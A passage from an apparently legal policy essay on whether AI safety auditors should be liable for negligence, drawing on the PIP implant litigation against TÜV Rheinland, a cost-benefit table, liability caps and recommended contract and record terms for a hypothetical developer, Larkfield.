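Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed in 2012, sued the firm for €40,000. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what a notified body has to do. In February 2017, the EU court held in *Schmitt* (C-219/15) that notified bodies have no general duty to make surprise visits, test the devices or read business records. But a notified body that has evidence that a device may not meet the requirements must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations.

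The EU court also held that certification exists to protect patients, and left it to each country to decide when a careless certifier must compensate them. The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim that June because nothing had given TÜV Rheinland sufficient reason to investigate further. In a health insurer's case in 2020, the same court accepted that German law could in principle make a notified body liable, and sent the case back for a new decision on the facts.

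A court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that judgment in 2015, and France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018. PIP's purchase records, which were central to the dispute, showed that the company had bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. An inspector could have noticed this by comparing gel purchases with implant sales. In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent and was liable to women who received implants from September 2006 onwards. That ruling came eleven years after the fraud was discovered and did not end the litigation.

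These cases show that injured people can hold a checker liable, but the process is slow and the outcome depends on the country. They also suggest a sensible standard for AI auditors, who can't re-run every test but should investigate when the evidence is inconsistent. If Larkfield's auditor saw that the new model had scored nine and the older, weaker one twelve, it had reason to investigate, and an hour spent reading the logs might have exposed the bug.

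Unlike the PIP patients, Larkfield's patient could probably get compensation from the developer, because a large frontier developer can probably pay. Suing the auditor would matter more if a disaster bankrupted the developer. American claimants would lack the help that the EU court gave Schmitt, because the Illinois audit law does not specify whether the audit is meant to benefit people a model might injure.

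### Would liability improve audits or drive auditors away?

Suppose Larkfield's auditor could spend an extra $200,000 to read the raw logs, reducing its chance of missing a serious fault from 3% to 1%. If a missed fault causes $100 million in harm on average, reading the logs prevents an expected $2 million of harm (2% × $100 million). That is ten times the cost, but an auditor that nobody can sue saves $200,000 by not reading the logs.

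| Most the auditor can lose | Expected saving from reading the logs | Does it pay to spend $200,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | No |
| $5 million | $100,000 | No |
| $10 million | $200,000 | Break-even |
| $50 million | $1 million | Yes |
| $100 million | $2 million | Yes |

The table assumes that courts hold a careless auditor liable whenever a missed fault causes harm. In practice, some injured people never sue and others fail to prove their case, so the auditor would need more at stake than the table shows.

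Unlimited liability adds little when the auditor is a small firm. An auditor with only $50 million in assets and insurance can't lose more than that, whether the harm is $100 million or $10 billion. But the threat of a ruinous claim could still lead it to refuse the work. The court in *Bily* worried that accountants would do this, and AI has far fewer auditors, so refusals would matter more. METR, which takes no payment for its work at OpenAI, would have no fees from that work to pay for insurance.

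The federal FRONTIER Act would shield independent verification organisations from lawsuits, which avoids this problem but goes too far. Revoking a careless firm's licence compensates nobody, and a regulator may hesitate to do it when few firms are licensed.

German law takes a compromise approach to financial auditors. When the client is a listed company, it caps the auditor's liability to that client at €16 million for ordinary negligence and sets no cap for gross negligence. A similar rule for AI would let injured people recover up to a fixed amount from a careless auditor, require the auditor to insure for that amount, and lift the cap for dishonesty or gross negligence. Lawmakers would have to set the amount high enough to give auditors a financial reason to be careful, and raise it as the insurance market grows.

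### Records and contract terms

A contract can determine who finally pays, but it can't transfer the developer's legal duty. Suppose the patient and the hospital win $40 million from Larkfield Inc., and the contractor had agreed to indemnify Larkfield, or cover its losses, for the contractor's mistakes. If the contract capped that indemnity at $2 million, Larkfield would still bear $38 million. If a developer wants more protection, the contractor will add the cost of insurance to its fee.

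No one can claim on an indemnity until they know who made the mistake. The contract should assign each task to a named party and leave any unlisted task with the developer, as American drug-trial rules do. The records below would let an investigator trace the false nine from the scoring script to the release decision.

| Record or term | What it should contain | What it would establish in Larkfield's case |
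|---|---|---|
| Named approver | The people who accept the test result and approve the release | Who accepted the nine without opening the logs |
| Test specification | The checkpoint, harness, tools, token budget, scoring rules and danger threshold | Whether the contractor or Larkfield wrote the faulty scoring rule |
| Raw logs | Full transcripts and network records, with a second copy outside the contractor's control | That the model solved seventeen tasks |
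| Deviations | Every departure from the specification, with the reason and the person who approved it | Whether someone changed the scoring script after the trial runs |
| Duty to report | A deadline for telling the developer, the auditor and other customers about an error | Whether Larkfield could have added the filters before the attack |
| Right to inspect subcontractors | The name of every subcontractor, and access to its staff and records | Whether another firm wrote the script |
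| Indemnity | The losses it covers, the cap, the exceptions and proof of insurance | How much of the $40 million Larkfield can recover |
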